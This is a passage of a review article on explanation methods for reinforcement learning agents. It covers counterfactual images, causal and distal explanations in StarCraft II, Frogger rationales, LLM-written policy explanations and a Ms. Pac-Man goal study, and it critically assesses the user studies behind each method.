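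An altered image can be useful even if the action predicted for it is wrong. Suppose an image moves a ghost closer to Pac-Man, with the prediction that he will now turn round. If the ghost is still too far away to make him turn, the prediction is false, but the image still correctly shows that the ghost matters, which would help someone asked to name the important object. In Space Invaders, the useful clue was the object that stayed still, so participants could find the flaw even if every predicted action was wrong.

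The failures matter much more for other purposes. An engineer who wants to know why an agent took a detour might see an image without the ghost and conclude that the ghost was the cause. If the agent would take the same detour without the ghost, the engineer will try to fix the wrong thing. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* warns that counterfactuals that don't deliver the promised outcome waste people's effort and erode their trust. Participants in the two image studies had no way to tell which images were false, so the results don't show how people would react to finding out.

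Researchers could avoid much of this, since checking an image only requires running the agent on it. They could discard or label the failures, although some screens would then have no explanation. A valid image may still be a poor explanation. If it removes a ghost and also blurs a pill, the agent may have reacted to the blur.

### Looking for states the agent can reach

*RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) builds this check into the search. It starts from the current state, tries sequences of actions in the game, and keeps only states where the agent chooses a′. Its validity is therefore 1 by design, and every state obeys the rules of the game.

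The search also changes the meaning of "close". Two states can look almost identical and yet be many moves apart, for instance when a wall separates two neighbouring squares. The method measures distance with three quantities, all of which should be low:

- R is the number of actions needed to reach the new state.
- F is 1 minus the probability that the agent would take those actions itself.
- S is the probability that the agent won't choose a′ after all, because something in the game has changed along the way.

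It picks the state with the lowest weighted sum. For example, if the new state is three moves away and the agent would make each move with probability 0.8, F is 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49. If the agent chooses a′ in nine out of ten simulated attempts, S is 0.1.

However, the method sometimes finds no counterfactual state. In a five-by-five grid game where an agent has to shoot a dragon, it found one in 75% of cases. About two thirds of the failures involved actions that a well-trained agent would never take. The newer image method always produced an answer in this game, but its validity was only 0.58 and 24% of its states broke the rules.

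Gajcin and Dusparic then tested the two methods on 121 people who passed attention checks. For each of two agents, participants studied ten states with their counterfactuals and predicted the agent's action in ten new ones. Those who had seen reachable states were right 76.2% of the time, compared with 70.9% for the other group (one-sided p = 0.0185), a difference of about one correct answer in 20.

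The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either method was better than just watching the agents. It also doesn't isolate the effect of validity, because the two sets of counterfactuals differed in several ways. The researchers removed unrealistic states from the study, which probably helped the image method. That method was designed for Atari screens, not a small grid.

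Participants again struggled to choose between agents. One agent avoided costly actions and the other finished as fast as possible, and participants had to say which to use to save money and which to save time. The group shown reachable states was right 53% of the time and the other group 59%, where guessing would give 50%. The difference wasn't significant. Participants rated the reachable states as more useful, detailed and complete, but not as more trustworthy.

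### Later work

Since then, researchers have improved the generators more often than they have tested them on people. *SAFE-RL* (2024) produced images with fewer changed pixels than earlier methods, for a simulated motorway as well as Atari games, but did not include a user study. *ACTER* (2024) looked for changes to an agent's recent actions instead of its screen. In a motorway simulation, it found changes that would have prevented the crash in 89% of the failed drives.

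*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* later tested whether 70 participants could work out why a simulated robot had failed to make coffee. In each of four scenes, someone had removed, moved or blocked an object. Everyone watched a video and saw four snapshots of the robot's attempt. The 37 people in the explanation group also saw, next to each snapshot, a generated image of what the world should have looked like for the robot to take the right action. Participants chose an object and a description of what had happened to it, with a 1 in 16 chance of guessing both correctly. The explanation group identified the causes significantly better than the control group.

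This is closer to practical use than picking out a ship that never moves, because the person could put the object back. But the researchers deliberately trained the robot in a kitchen that never changed, so the generated images probably looked much like the original kitchen. The 33 people in the control group never saw that kitchen intact. An ordinary photograph of it might have helped them as much as the generated images would, without explaining anything about the robot's policy.

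## Answering why and why not

A counterfactual image shows a change that should lead to a different action, but viewers have to work out the reason. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) describes a system designed to give the reason in words. It answers questions about why an agent playing the strategy game StarCraft II took an action and why it didn't take a different one.

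### A causal graph of the game

In StarCraft II, players build a base and an army and try to destroy the enemy's. The researchers used a reduced version with four actions: building supply depots, building barracks, training marines and attacking. Nine variables describe the state of the game, such as the number of barracks or of enemy units destroyed. The researchers drew arrows between these variables by hand and labelled each arrow with an action. Training marines, for example, links supply depots and barracks to the size of the army. While the agent trained, regression models estimated the size of each effect.

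Suppose the agent has one supply depot, two barracks and 22 army units. It builds a supply depot, and a user asks why it didn't build barracks. The system answers as follows:

1. It follows the arrows from the action the agent took to the reward. More supply depots allow a larger army, which destroys more enemy units and buildings.
2. It does the same for barracks, which also lead to a larger army and the same reward.
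3. It uses the regression models to estimate the conditions under which building barracks would be the right choice. Here, the only difference is that the agent would have three supply depots.
4. It compares the two cases, finds that they differ in the number of supply depots (one against three), and fills in a sentence template.

The resulting explanation is that building a supply depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more supply depots, and the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. It omits the numbers one and three, which would be the most useful part for predicting when the agent will switch to barracks.

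The answer comes from a model of the game, not from the agent's policy. For a "why" question, the system follows the arrows from whatever action the agent took, so it can justify a bad action as easily as a good one. If an agent kept building far too many supply depots, the system would still explain each one as a step towards destroying the enemy.

Madumal and colleagues checked their model by using it to predict the agent's actions, assuming that the agent plays close to optimally. The best version was right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II but only 56.9% of the time for a simulated walking robot, whose actions are continuous. The StarCraft II agent therefore mostly did what the model recommends, which makes the explanations more believable for that agent but not for a flawed one.

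### Better predictions without more trust

The researchers divided 120 online participants equally into four groups. Everyone watched five 15-second clips of the agent. Three groups could ask as many "why" and "why not" questions as they liked, and the fourth saw only the game. Participants then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action, earning two points for a correct answer and one for "I don't know".

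| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Relevant variable | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The relevant-variable explanations came from an older method and stated only that an action was likely to increase some variable. The causal group scored significantly higher than the group given these explanations (p = 0.034) and the group given none (p = 0.006). The group given more detailed causal explanations did not score significantly higher than either.

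Participants must have rarely answered "I don't know", because the averages hardly changed when the researchers gave no points for that answer. So although answering that way every time would score 8, it doesn't explain the lower averages. The causal group predicted correctly about 68% of the time and the group without explanations about 53%. The difference is 1.2 predictions out of eight, with a confidence interval from roughly 0.3 to 2.1.

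People's ratings didn't follow the same pattern. The causal group rated its explanations as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the relevant-variable group did. But it didn't give significantly higher ratings for how well the explanations helped it understand the agent, and none of the four trust ratings differed significantly between the groups. In this study, people learned something they didn't notice learning, or at least didn't report. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need to interact with the agent for longer before they trust it, or that the agent was not a trustworthy player.

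### Naming what comes next

The team then asked 30 people to explain a StarCraft agent in their own words. Many of the 240 explanations mentioned something the agent would do later. One participant wrote that the agent would want barracks so that it could train soldiers. Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, where one event enables a second and the second causes a third.

The follow-up paper, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), adds to the answer the later action that the current one enables, called the "distal" action. If the agent trains a marine and a user asks why it didn't build barracks, the answer is that the agent has fewer than the optimal 18 army units, and that training a marine enables an attack. A neural network predicts the distal action from the agent's past play.

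The follow-up also bases its explanations more directly on the agent's policy. Its system trains a small decision tree to imitate the agent and looks for the condition that separates one action from another. Suppose the tree chooses supply depots when there are more than two barracks, and the agent has three. To answer "why not barracks?", the system lowers that number to 1.99, just below the threshold, and the tree switches to building barracks. This explains the agent's choices to the extent that the tree copies them correctly. The tree predicted 97% of the StarCraft agent's actions and 68% of the walking robot's. The researchers still had to draw the causal graph by hand.

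Ninety people tried three scenarios, each with a different type of explanation, and answered four questions per scenario. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Scenario | None | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescuing a lost unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building together with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Distal explanations were significantly better than none in all three scenarios, but better than causal ones only in the third. The earlier result for causal explanations got less support, as they were significantly better than no explanation only in the first scenario (p = 0.019). That test treats all the answers as independent, although each person gave four, and a test on each participant's score gives p = 0.056. The second study had only four questions per scenario, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

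The large gain in the third scenario needs a different interpretation from the others. Participants controlled part of the map and had to help the agent construct the series of buildings needed to produce an elite unit. They had to say what they would do next, not what the agent would do. An explanation that names a later action can reveal part of the building order, which is what a person needs for this task. The 81% shows that people learned how to help, but they could have done so without understanding how the agent made its choices.

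### Showing the other outcome

Amitai and colleagues paired reward bars with motorway clips that show what would have happened if the agent had taken its second-best action. The simulator runs that one action, and the agent then drives normally for several more steps, so the clips need no causal graph. The real car appears in green, and the alternative is a red rectangle that moves away from it.

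To choose which clips to show, the method compares the agent's own estimate of future reward, V, at the end of the two drives:

importance = | V(end of real drive) − V(end of alternative drive) |

If the agent values its position at 20 after its own choice and at 14 after the alternative, the importance is 6. Amitai and colleagues first tried selecting states by the difference in Q-values, as HIGHLIGHTS does, but the two drives were often almost identical because the car soon returned to its original path.

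These clips show what the agent would do in the simulator, but viewers have to infer why it preferred one outcome. That may be why the clips worked best with reward bars, which show the agent's expected rewards. On their own, the clips were not significantly better than the bars in either experiment. In the second experiment, 28 of 49 participants ranked the clips first, although they answered only 40% of the questions correctly with them, the lowest accuracy of the three explanations. In the first experiment, the group with a plain video summary had the highest average satisfaction (5.4 out of 7) and the lowest accuracy, though the differences in satisfaction weren't significant.

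The agent's second choice may not be the alternative the viewer had in mind. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) recommends letting users name the alternative themselves. That study concerned agents programmed with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, not reinforcement learning agents. Its contrastive explanations, which compare an action with an alternative, increased trust and self-rated understanding. In some scenarios, however, people given no explanation were more confident that the system was behaving correctly than people given a full one.

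*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lets the user choose the alternative. It trains extra models, called influence predictors, to estimate how strongly each source of reward or penalty affects the states the agent expects to pass through. If the agent goes down and the user asks why it didn't go up, the system compares the influences along the two routes and might find that the upper route passes a source of large penalties. The agent's policy combines all rewards into one preference, so it doesn't contain this breakdown in a readable form. Reward bars offer a similar breakdown, but for a single action rather than a whole route.

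### Learning from crashes

The counterfactual sequences in *ACTER* show what the agent should have done differently to avoid a failure. The researchers recruited 60 people online and split them into two groups. Both groups studied ten crashes in a motorway simulation. For each crash, one group saw which earlier action the agent could have changed and what it should have done instead. The other group saw only which action to change.

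Participants then watched new crashes without explanations. They had to identify the action to change and choose a better one. The researchers dropped one of the ten test questions because of a display error.

| Task | With alternative action | Without alternative action |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the action to change | 42.6% | 42.2% |
| Chose an action that avoided the crash | 17.0% | 18.5% |

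With 30 people per group and nine questions each, the groups' totals differed by one correct answer in the first task and four in the second. If the answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the second difference would run from about 8 percentage points in favour of the simpler explanation to 5 in favour of the fuller one. Answers from the same person are probably related, so the true interval is somewhat wider, but seeing the alternative is unlikely to help much.

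The group that saw alternative actions nevertheless rated its explanations as more useful, detailed and actionable, and reported more confidence in its understanding of the agent. The researchers call this false confidence a worrying discovery. The evidence for it is fairly weak, because they ran eight one-sided tests on the ratings and none of the results, including the one for confidence (p = 0.034), would be significant after a Bonferroni correction.

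The researchers think the task was too complex for counterfactuals alone. Earlier studies showed people one state at a time, but participants in this study had to connect a series of states and actions with a crash. They also leave open whether experts would benefit more.

The right correction also depends on the traffic. Learning that the car should have moved left to avoid one crash is little help in the next if there is a vehicle on the left. Participants needed a general rule, such as checking for space before changing lanes, and ten separate corrections may not have been enough to reveal one. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether knowing which action to change helped.

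### Experts with a causal graph

Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) returned to causal graphs in *CausalXRL*, but without drawing them by hand. They used MicroRTS, a simplified strategy game. Experts choose the variables, such as the number of units of each type on each side, and the method learns the arrows from recorded games. For every pair of variables, a statistical model estimates how changing one would affect the other while the rest stay the same. The method draws an arrow if at least 97.5% of the estimates have the same sign. A local version of the graph shows how strong each effect is in the current state.

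The researchers recruited eight experienced strategy-game players, who had played such games for more than 1,000 hours on average. In a behaviour-prediction test, each person answered one question with the local graph and a different one without it. All eight answered correctly with the graph, and four did without it. An exact test comparing each person's two answers gives p = 0.125. Zhang and colleagues say they didn't design the study for statistical comparisons.

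It is also unclear what the control group could see. According to the main text, these participants could look at earlier states and at SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributes to a prediction. The appendix mentions only the current and earlier states. In both accounts, people with the graph could not look at earlier states, so the graph was not the only difference between the conditions.

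The questions suited the graph very well. One question was how the agent would respond to an enemy building heavy units, with answers such as "build barracks, then more ranged units". The graph for that state had arrows from barracks to ranged units and from ranged units to enemy heavy units. Participants could look at the graph while answering, whereas people in the StarCraft studies and the motorway crash study had to apply what they had learned to new clips. The result shows that experts could read the graph, but it is weaker evidence that they had learned how the agent plays.

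The average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, were high:

| Statement | Whole-game graph | Local graph |
|---|---|---|
| Helped me understand | 4.50 | 4.63 |
| Satisfying | 4.00 | 4.50 |
| Sufficient | 3.75 | 4.38 |
| Confident the agent will act accordingly | – | 4.38 |
| Can anticipate the next moves | – | 4.00 |
| Consistent with the agent's strategy | – | 4.75 |

The control condition has no matching ratings, so these figures don't show that the graphs increased trust. A pair of arrows showing that heavy and ranged units reduce each other's numbers confused one expert until the experimenter helped them see it as a trade-off in production. Both arrows disappear from the whole-game graph under a stricter threshold, so an explanation can make sense to an expert even when the evidence for it is relatively weak. Zhang and colleagues describe the graphs as models of the agent's behaviour, not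 of its internal reasoning.

### Causes or facts about the game

Causal explanations of a strategy game teach people how the game works. Someone who has never played StarCraft learns that supply depots and barracks make a larger army possible, and can then predict what any sensible player would do. The group without explanations had to work this out from short clips, so its lower score might reflect less knowledge of the game rather than a worse understanding of the agent.

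Some of the StarCraft results count against this interpretation. The relevant-variable explanations also contained facts about the game, but people who saw them did hardly better than people who saw no explanations. Adding detail to the causal explanations didn't improve predictions either, so the amount of information alone doesn't explain the scores. Self-rated StarCraft experience did not correlate significantly with prediction scores, though the average participant had little experience and the game was simplified.

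But the causal explanations connected several steps, while the relevant-variable ones gave only a single effect. The advantage could come from people learning the whole chain of facts about the game, without learning anything specific to this agent. The building task in the distal study supports this possibility, since the improvement was largest when people had to choose their own next action.

The same problem affects comparisons of explanations for teams of agents. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested explanations of when a team of search-and-rescue agents would complete a task and why it had failed to. People answered better with the new explanations, which the paper attributes to information about how the agents' tasks depend on one another. The competing explanations lacked this information. That is a good reason to prefer the new explanations,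 but the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from their form and how much from the extra information.

The motorway crash study comes closest to making that separation, because both groups saw which action to change but only one saw the alternative. It found no benefit from showing the alternative, but it tested corrections to individual crashes rather than a causal account of the agent.

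A more direct test would give the control group a short guide to the game with the same facts as the causal explanations, but nothing about the agent. It would also include an agent with an odd habit, such as building barracks long after it has enough. The guide should help people predict a sensible agent as well as an explanation does, but only an explanation that draws on the agent's own policy should help them predict the odd one.

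## Human-sounding reasons from a Frogger agent

A rationale generator learns from what people say while they play, whereas the StarCraft explanations came from a model of the game. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Rationalization* that an agent should explain a move the way a person who had made it would. They used Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then jumps from log to log across a river.

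Ehsan and colleagues argue that people often don't know exactly why they did something, so they come up with a plausible reason when asked. In their view, listeners accept such reasons and feel they have learned something about the speaker. They thought an agent could give reasons of this kind quickly enough to be useful while it acts, and in words that need no technical background. They openly gave up some accuracy for speed, and wrote that people who need a more accurate account may also need other tools.

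### Learning from players who think aloud

For the first version, 12 players explained 225 moves, and the researchers used these explanations to write a grammar that produced the training text. Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, used the players' own words instead. They collected over 2,000 moves with reasons from 60 people. The method works as follows:

1. The game pauses for ten seconds after each move while the player says why they made it. Software transcribes the speech, and the player can correct the text.
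2. The researchers turn the board into a string of symbols and add the frog's position, the latest move and the number of lives left.
3. A neural network of a type common in machine translation learns to translate these strings into the players' sentences.
4. When the frog makes a new move, the network receives the new string and writes a sentence.

The researchers trained two versions. The "focused-view" network receives only the seven-by-seven area around the frog and tends to generate short reasons, such as that the path ahead was clear. The "complete-view" network receives the whole board and generates longer reasons, which often mention what might happen next. Some sentences repeat what look like transcription errors, such as one about making sure "that the laws are aligned", where the player must have said "logs".

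### One sentence for two different agents

The 2019 paper describes the method as translating an agent's "internal state" into language, which could give the impression that the network has access to the agent's calculations. The network actually receives the state of the game and the move. If s is the state, a is the action and g is the trained network, the rationale is

r = g(s, a)

The agent's Q-values don't appear in the formula. Suppose a frog has a car on its left and moves right. One agent makes this move because it has learned that cars are dangerous. Another has learned nothing about cars and moves right because it earns a bonus for reaching the right-hand edge. The network receives the same string in both cases, so it writes the same sentence about avoiding the car, even though only the first agent moved for that reason.

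Someone who already knows the state and the move therefore learns nothing more about how the agent chose by reading the rationale. Formally, I(r; Q | s, a) = 0, meaning that the rationale r and the Q-values Q share no information once the state s and the move a are known. This still holds if the network picks its words partly at random, because the random choices are independent of the Q-values.

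A rationale can still be correct if the agent happened to learn the same reasons as people. But the researchers chose Frogger partly because reinforcement learning agents don't learn to play it the way people do. They also found that a Q-learning agent can play well when it sees only a limited area around the frog. A complete-view rationale for such an agent could cite a distant log that the agent can't see.

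### How people rated the rationales

In the 2017 study, 53 people watched three robots make the same moves in a version of Frogger with a new setting. One robot gave rationales, a second announced each move ("I will move right"), and the third displayed numbers. Participants ranked the rationales as significantly more satisfying than the announcements (p = 0.006) and the numbers (p < 0.001). One participant said the robot that gave rationales "felt like a friend rather than a robot".

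The larger of the two 2019 studies had 128 participants in two equal groups. Everyone watched the same five moves, each with three rationales: one from the network, one picked at random from the players' sentences, and one that three researchers had agreed was the best human reason for that move. One group saw focused-view rationales from the network and the other saw complete-view ones. Participants rated every rationale from 1 to 5 on four statements:

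- Confidence: the rationale makes them confident that the character can do its task.
- Human-likeness: it looks as if a human made it.
- Adequate justification: it adequately justifies the action.
- Understandability: it helped them understand why the agent behaved as it did.

Both versions of the network did significantly better than random sentences on all four. The estimated difference was 1.90, which is large on a five-point scale. The best human rationales did significantly better than the network's.

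The random sentences were a very weak comparison, because they often described objects that weren't in the scene. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge this and say the comparison only shows that the network's sentences aren't nonsense. The ratings also depended on which other sentences were on the screen. Both groups saw the same human rationales, but the group that saw them next to complete-view sentences rated them lower. The researchers think participants were rating the three rationales relative to one another.

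In the other 2019 study, 65 new participants compared the network's short and detailed rationales directly. Most preferred the detailed ones:

| Question | Short | Detailed |
|---|---|---|
| Which makes you more confident in the agent? | 15 | 48 |
| Which would you want after a robot's mistake? | 17 | 46 |
| Which would you want after an unexpected action? | 18 | 45 |

All three differences were significant. Participants thought the detailed rationales showed planning and an awareness of the whole board, and many were willing to overlook grammatical errors. People who preferred the short ones found them easier to follow, especially for working out what had gone wrong at a single step. The comparison covered only five moves, and the questions about mistakes and unexpected actions were hypothetical.

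The most important limitation is that human players, not a reinforcement learning policy, made all five moves. The researchers fed these moves to the network, which wrote rationales for them, and participants rated their confidence in "the agent". The ratings therefore can't show whether rationales describe a reinforcement learning policy correctly. Participants evidently attributed the plans in the rationales to the character on the screen. One participant who preferred detailed rationales after a mistake wrote, "I could then fix a problem within that reasoning". With a trained agent, that person might try to fix reasoning that the agent never used.

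### Why a convincing reason proves so little

Jacovi and Goldberg explain in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* why better ratings wouldn't solve this problem. People could judge whether an explanation is faithful only if they already knew how the model reached its decision, and then they wouldn't need the explanation. Comparing the explanation with reasons that people have written doesn't help either, because it only shows whether the model's supposed reasons resemble human ones. The first Frogger paper measured accuracy this way, and the network's sentences matched the grammar for the situation 69% to 80% of the time, compared with 17% to 20% for always choosing the most common type of reason. These figures show that the network learned to write appropriate sentences, but not that the sentences gave the agent's actual reasons.

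Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same argument to measures of how well people perform with an explanation. Suppose the Frogger network produces garbled sentences in unusual situations, and the agent also tends to make mistakes in the same situations. People who distrust the agent whenever its rationale sounds odd will make better decisions, even though the rationales reveal nothing about how it chooses its actions. Good performance on an objective task therefore doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful either. *XRL-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for explanations of reinforcement learning agents, also warns about explanations that are merely persuasive.

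Experiments on the agents showed that some saliency maps and counterfactual images were misleading, but the Frogger studies never tested rationales this way, for instance by removing a car that a rationale mentioned.

The case for rationales is strongest when people mainly want a robot to be pleasant and easy to follow, and its actual reasons for acting matter little. The case is much weaker for diagnosing failures, although that is one of the uses Ehsan and colleagues intended.

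### Unlabelled numbers

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) reused the three robots from the 2017 study in a larger experiment, which makes it easier to see how much people's opinions depend on the form of an explanation. It compared 96 students taking a university AI course with 83 people recruited online who had no knowledge of AI or programming. Participants imagined that they were stranded on another planet and relied on robots to fetch food across a field of boulders and a river of lava.

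All three robots repeated the same moves, which came from one Q-learning agent. The number robot displayed the agent's Q-values for the current state, but nobody told participants what the numbers were or which action each belonged to. After watching every robot succeed and fail, participants ranked them on five qualities, with no ties allowed. In the table, "=" means that two robots' rankings didn't differ significantly:

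| Quality | AI students | People without AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | Reasons > moves > numbers | Reasons = moves > numbers |
| Confidence in the robot | Reasons > moves = numbers | Reasons = moves > numbers |
| Intelligence | Reasons > numbers > moves | No significant differences |
| Friendliness | Reasons > moves > numbers | Reasons > moves > numbers |
| Deserves a second chance | Reasons > moves = numbers | Reasons = moves > numbers |

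The robots made exactly the same moves, so the differences must come from their explanations. Despite their training, the AI students had more confidence in the robot that gave reasons. People without AI training were often content with a robot that just announced its moves, because they could check that it did what it had announced.

The students found the number robot harder to understand than the one that announced its moves, yet they ranked it as more intelligent (p = 0.011). Many took the numbers as a sign of logical calculation and thought they could use them for debugging later, even if they couldn't make sense of them yet. Some people without AI training also associated the numbers with intelligence, but they did so because they couldn't understand them. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent".

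Ehsan and colleagues call this "unwarranted faith in numbers". The numbers were the only faithful explanation of the three, since the agent chose the action with the highest Q-value, and a few students worked this out. But the other robots chose their moves by the same calculation, so the numbers were no reason to think that the robot that gave them was more intelligent.

The AI students ranked the number robot significantly higher than the other group did on confidence, understandability and second chances. The groups didn't differ significantly in how they ranked it on intelligence (p = 0.18), but the students ranked the robot that announced its moves lower on that measure (p = 0.031). Their preference for numbers may therefore partly reflect a low opinion of the alternative. The groups were similar in age and education, but one came from a single university and the other from an online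 work platform, so AI training wasn't the only difference between them.

An earlier version of this study led Ehsan and Riedl (2021) to propose a name for such effects in *Explainability Pitfalls*. An explainability pitfall is a harmful effect of an explanation that its designers neither intended nor expected, such as misplaced trust or an inflated idea of what the system can do. A dark pattern, by contrast, is a design that deliberately tricks users. The same display can be either. The researchers showed Q-values in good faith, but a company that knew about the effect could add meaningless numbers to make its product look clever.

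Ehsan and Riedl don't think designers can eliminate pitfalls, because nobody yet knows enough to predict when an explanation will cause one. They recommend studying different kinds of users, training designers and users to recognise the problem, and designing explanations that make people stop and think. For the number robot, this could mean asking users what would happen if the Q-values were different. They didn't test these remedies. Labels might be a simpler improvement, since the labelled reward bars in the motorway studies also showed parts of Q-values and helped viewers.

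Rationales could create the same kind of pitfall. The researchers designed them to be relatable, and they gave the AI students more confidence in a robot that was no better than the others.

### Language models and invented reasons

A large language model can write fluent reasons without anyone first collecting players' speech. In *Translate Policy to Language*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained one to explain agents' policies. They report that evaluators, a mixture of people and language models, predicted the agents' decisions more accurately from its explanations than from those produced by competing training methods. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) examines how model-written explanations of charts affect perceived understanding and perceived trust, so it leaves open whether readers understand any better.

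In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at false reasons. Their agents were a medic and an engineer, who clears rubble, in a simulated search-and-rescue mission. Some agents dealt with rubble and victims as soon as they found them ("rescue"), some explored every room first ("search"), and some followed a fixed route and ignored everything else. Hand-written rules controlled the agents, so the researchers knew the true reason for each move.

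Their method trains a decision tree to imitate the agent. For a given move, it takes the series of conditions that leads to that move in the tree, such as whether a room contains rubble, and passes them to a language model to put into words. The researchers compared this with giving the model examples of the agent's behaviour, or no information about its behaviour. An expert checked 20 of GPT-4's explanations for each combination. The rescue and search columns cover ambiguous situations, where both types of agent would make the same move. The figures show how often the explanation identified the agent's strategy:

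| Information about the agent | Rescue | Search | Fixed route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions from the tree | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Examples of its behaviour | 60% | 0% | 5% |
| None | 70% | 0% | 0% |

Without the tree, GPT-4 tended to assume that the agent was trying to rescue people, as a person probably would. So in these situations its explanations were often right for rescue agents and always wrong for search agents. This is the Frogger problem, since a reason based only on the situation and the move can't distinguish two agents that make the same move. A newer, better model would face the same difficulty without other information about the agent. The tree helps because the researchers fit it to the particular agent, although it copies the agent's behaviour and may not reflect how the agent computes its moves.

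Correct predictions didn't guarantee correct reasons either. GPT-4 noticed that the fixed-route agent kept moving north and south, and it correctly predicted 65% of the agent's next moves from examples of behaviour. But it never identified the reason for those moves.

Zhang and colleagues then tested the explanations on 29 university students. The students watched an agent, predicted its next move, read an explanation and predicted again. They did significantly better with the tree-based explanations than with no explanation, with explanations based on examples, or with the tree's conditions in a plain text template. The odds ratios ranged from 4 to 18, but the main text and the appendix assign them to different comparisons. Answering the same question twice might explain some of the improvement over no explanation, but not the advantage over the other explanations. The task also suited explanations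 that name a destination, because someone who reads that the engineer is heading for a particular room can often work out the next move without understanding the engineer's general strategy.

Students' preferences again didn't match how well the explanations helped them predict. They didn't significantly prefer the tree-based explanations to those based on examples, even though the tree-based ones led to much better predictions. They did prefer explanations written by a human expert, which didn't lead to significantly better or worse predictions than the tree-based ones.

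The students also marked anything in the explanations that seemed factually wrong or illogical. Zhang and colleagues found no significant relationship between these marks and the actual errors, and concluded that people can't reliably detect invented information. The evidence is too imprecise to support such a firm conclusion. The odds of marking an explanation were 1.62 times as high when it contained invented information, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.26 to 10, so the students could have been fairly good at noticing it or no good at all. Expertise may help, as it seems to have helped the graduate students who rejected an invented claim in a written policy summary.

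The interviews suggest that some people accept a false reason even when they notice it is false. Several students recognised that an explanation didn't match the agent's strategy but still liked it at least as much as the alternative, because it could have been true of a different agent.

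## Naming the goal of a Ms. Pac-Man agent

In the search-and-rescue study, an expert checked whether each explanation correctly described the agent's strategy. Towers and colleagues (2025) gave a similar task to 100 people recruited online. Participants looked at an explanation of a Ms. Pac-Man agent and had to say what the agent's goal was. Few studies have used the same test to compare such different explanations.

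### Four agents and an answer key

Single moves in Pac-Man come with no right answers, but an agent's goal does, because the researchers chose the reward. They trained four agents in the same maze and used the four rewards as the answer key. ("Energy pills" are the power pills of the other studies.)

| Goal | Reward | How often it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 for each dot | Every 2 or 3 steps |
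| Eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 for each energy pill or blue ghost | Every 20 to 30 steps |
| Survive | +0.5 for each step alive | Every step |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for each step alive | Every step |

The last goal is deliberately one that no sensible player would choose. Someone debugging an agent needs to recognise such behaviour, so the researchers wanted to know whether explanations would reveal it.

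One weakness of the answer key is that a reward shows what the researchers trained the agent to do, and an agent that learned badly may do something else. If the survival agent kept running into ghosts, "survive" would still be the correct answer.

The researchers picked 20 screens, five from each agent's play, favouring varied situations in which the choice of move mattered. They then produced explanations of what each of the four agents would do on every screen. This is a good design because every screen appeared equally often with every goal, so participants could not infer the goal from the screen alone. Each participant answered four questions per method, giving 400 answers per method and 1,600 in total.

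### Two explanations of the next move and two of the future

Two of the methods explained only the agent's next move. One was a SARFA saliency map, which highlights the parts of the screen that are specifically relevant to the chosen move. The other was a sentence stating the move, such as that the agent wants to go left.

The similar-moment video shows what happened after a comparable situation in earlier play. Towers (2025) explains the matching in his doctoral thesis, *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*. A screen produces a pattern of activity inside the agent's network, and a second network compresses that pattern into 16 numbers. The researchers did this for 40,000 recorded screens. Two moments count as similar if their 16 numbers are close, so the match depends on how the agent processes a screen as well as on what the screen looks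 like.

The reward forecast splits the Q-value by time. (The bars in the tank game split it by type of reward.) Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, start from the fact that a Q-value is a sum of expected rewards:

Q(s, a) = E[R₀] + γ E[R₁] + γ² E[R₂] + …

Here Rₖ is the reward k steps ahead and E stands for its expected value. An ordinary network outputs only the total. Their version outputs a separate number for each of the next N rewards, and one more for everything after that. Their example is a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each, with γ = 0.95:

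| Route | Now | 1 step ahead | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

The two Q-values are close, and only the separate numbers show that one route gives its reward all at once and the other gives it bit by bit.

The network learns these numbers from the forecasts it makes one step later. The reward it expects in five steps should equal γ times the reward it will expect in four steps once it has made the next move. Only the first number is learned directly from a reward the agent has just received. Existing Atari agents retrained in this way played about as well as before.

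Participants saw a chart of the next 40 expected rewards. Towers expected people without technical knowledge to struggle with the chart, so participants also saw a one-sentence summary written by GPT-4o. An example in the thesis suggests that these summaries could be wrong. Given only the numbers for one forecast from an ordinary Ms. Pac-Man agent, GPT-4o reported rewards every six or seven steps. Given a description of the game as well, it listed nine dots between steps 2 and 34, which is one every four steps. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and the frequency of rewards is what distinguishes some of the goals.

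### Which explanations beat guessing

| Explanation | Accuracy | People with at least one of four right | People with three or four right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar-moment video | 53.0% | 91 | 44 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 87 | 9 |
| Next-action sentence | 28.7% | 72 | 8 |
| SARFA map | 22.5% | 67 | 5 |
| Expected from guessing | 25.0% | 68 | 5 |

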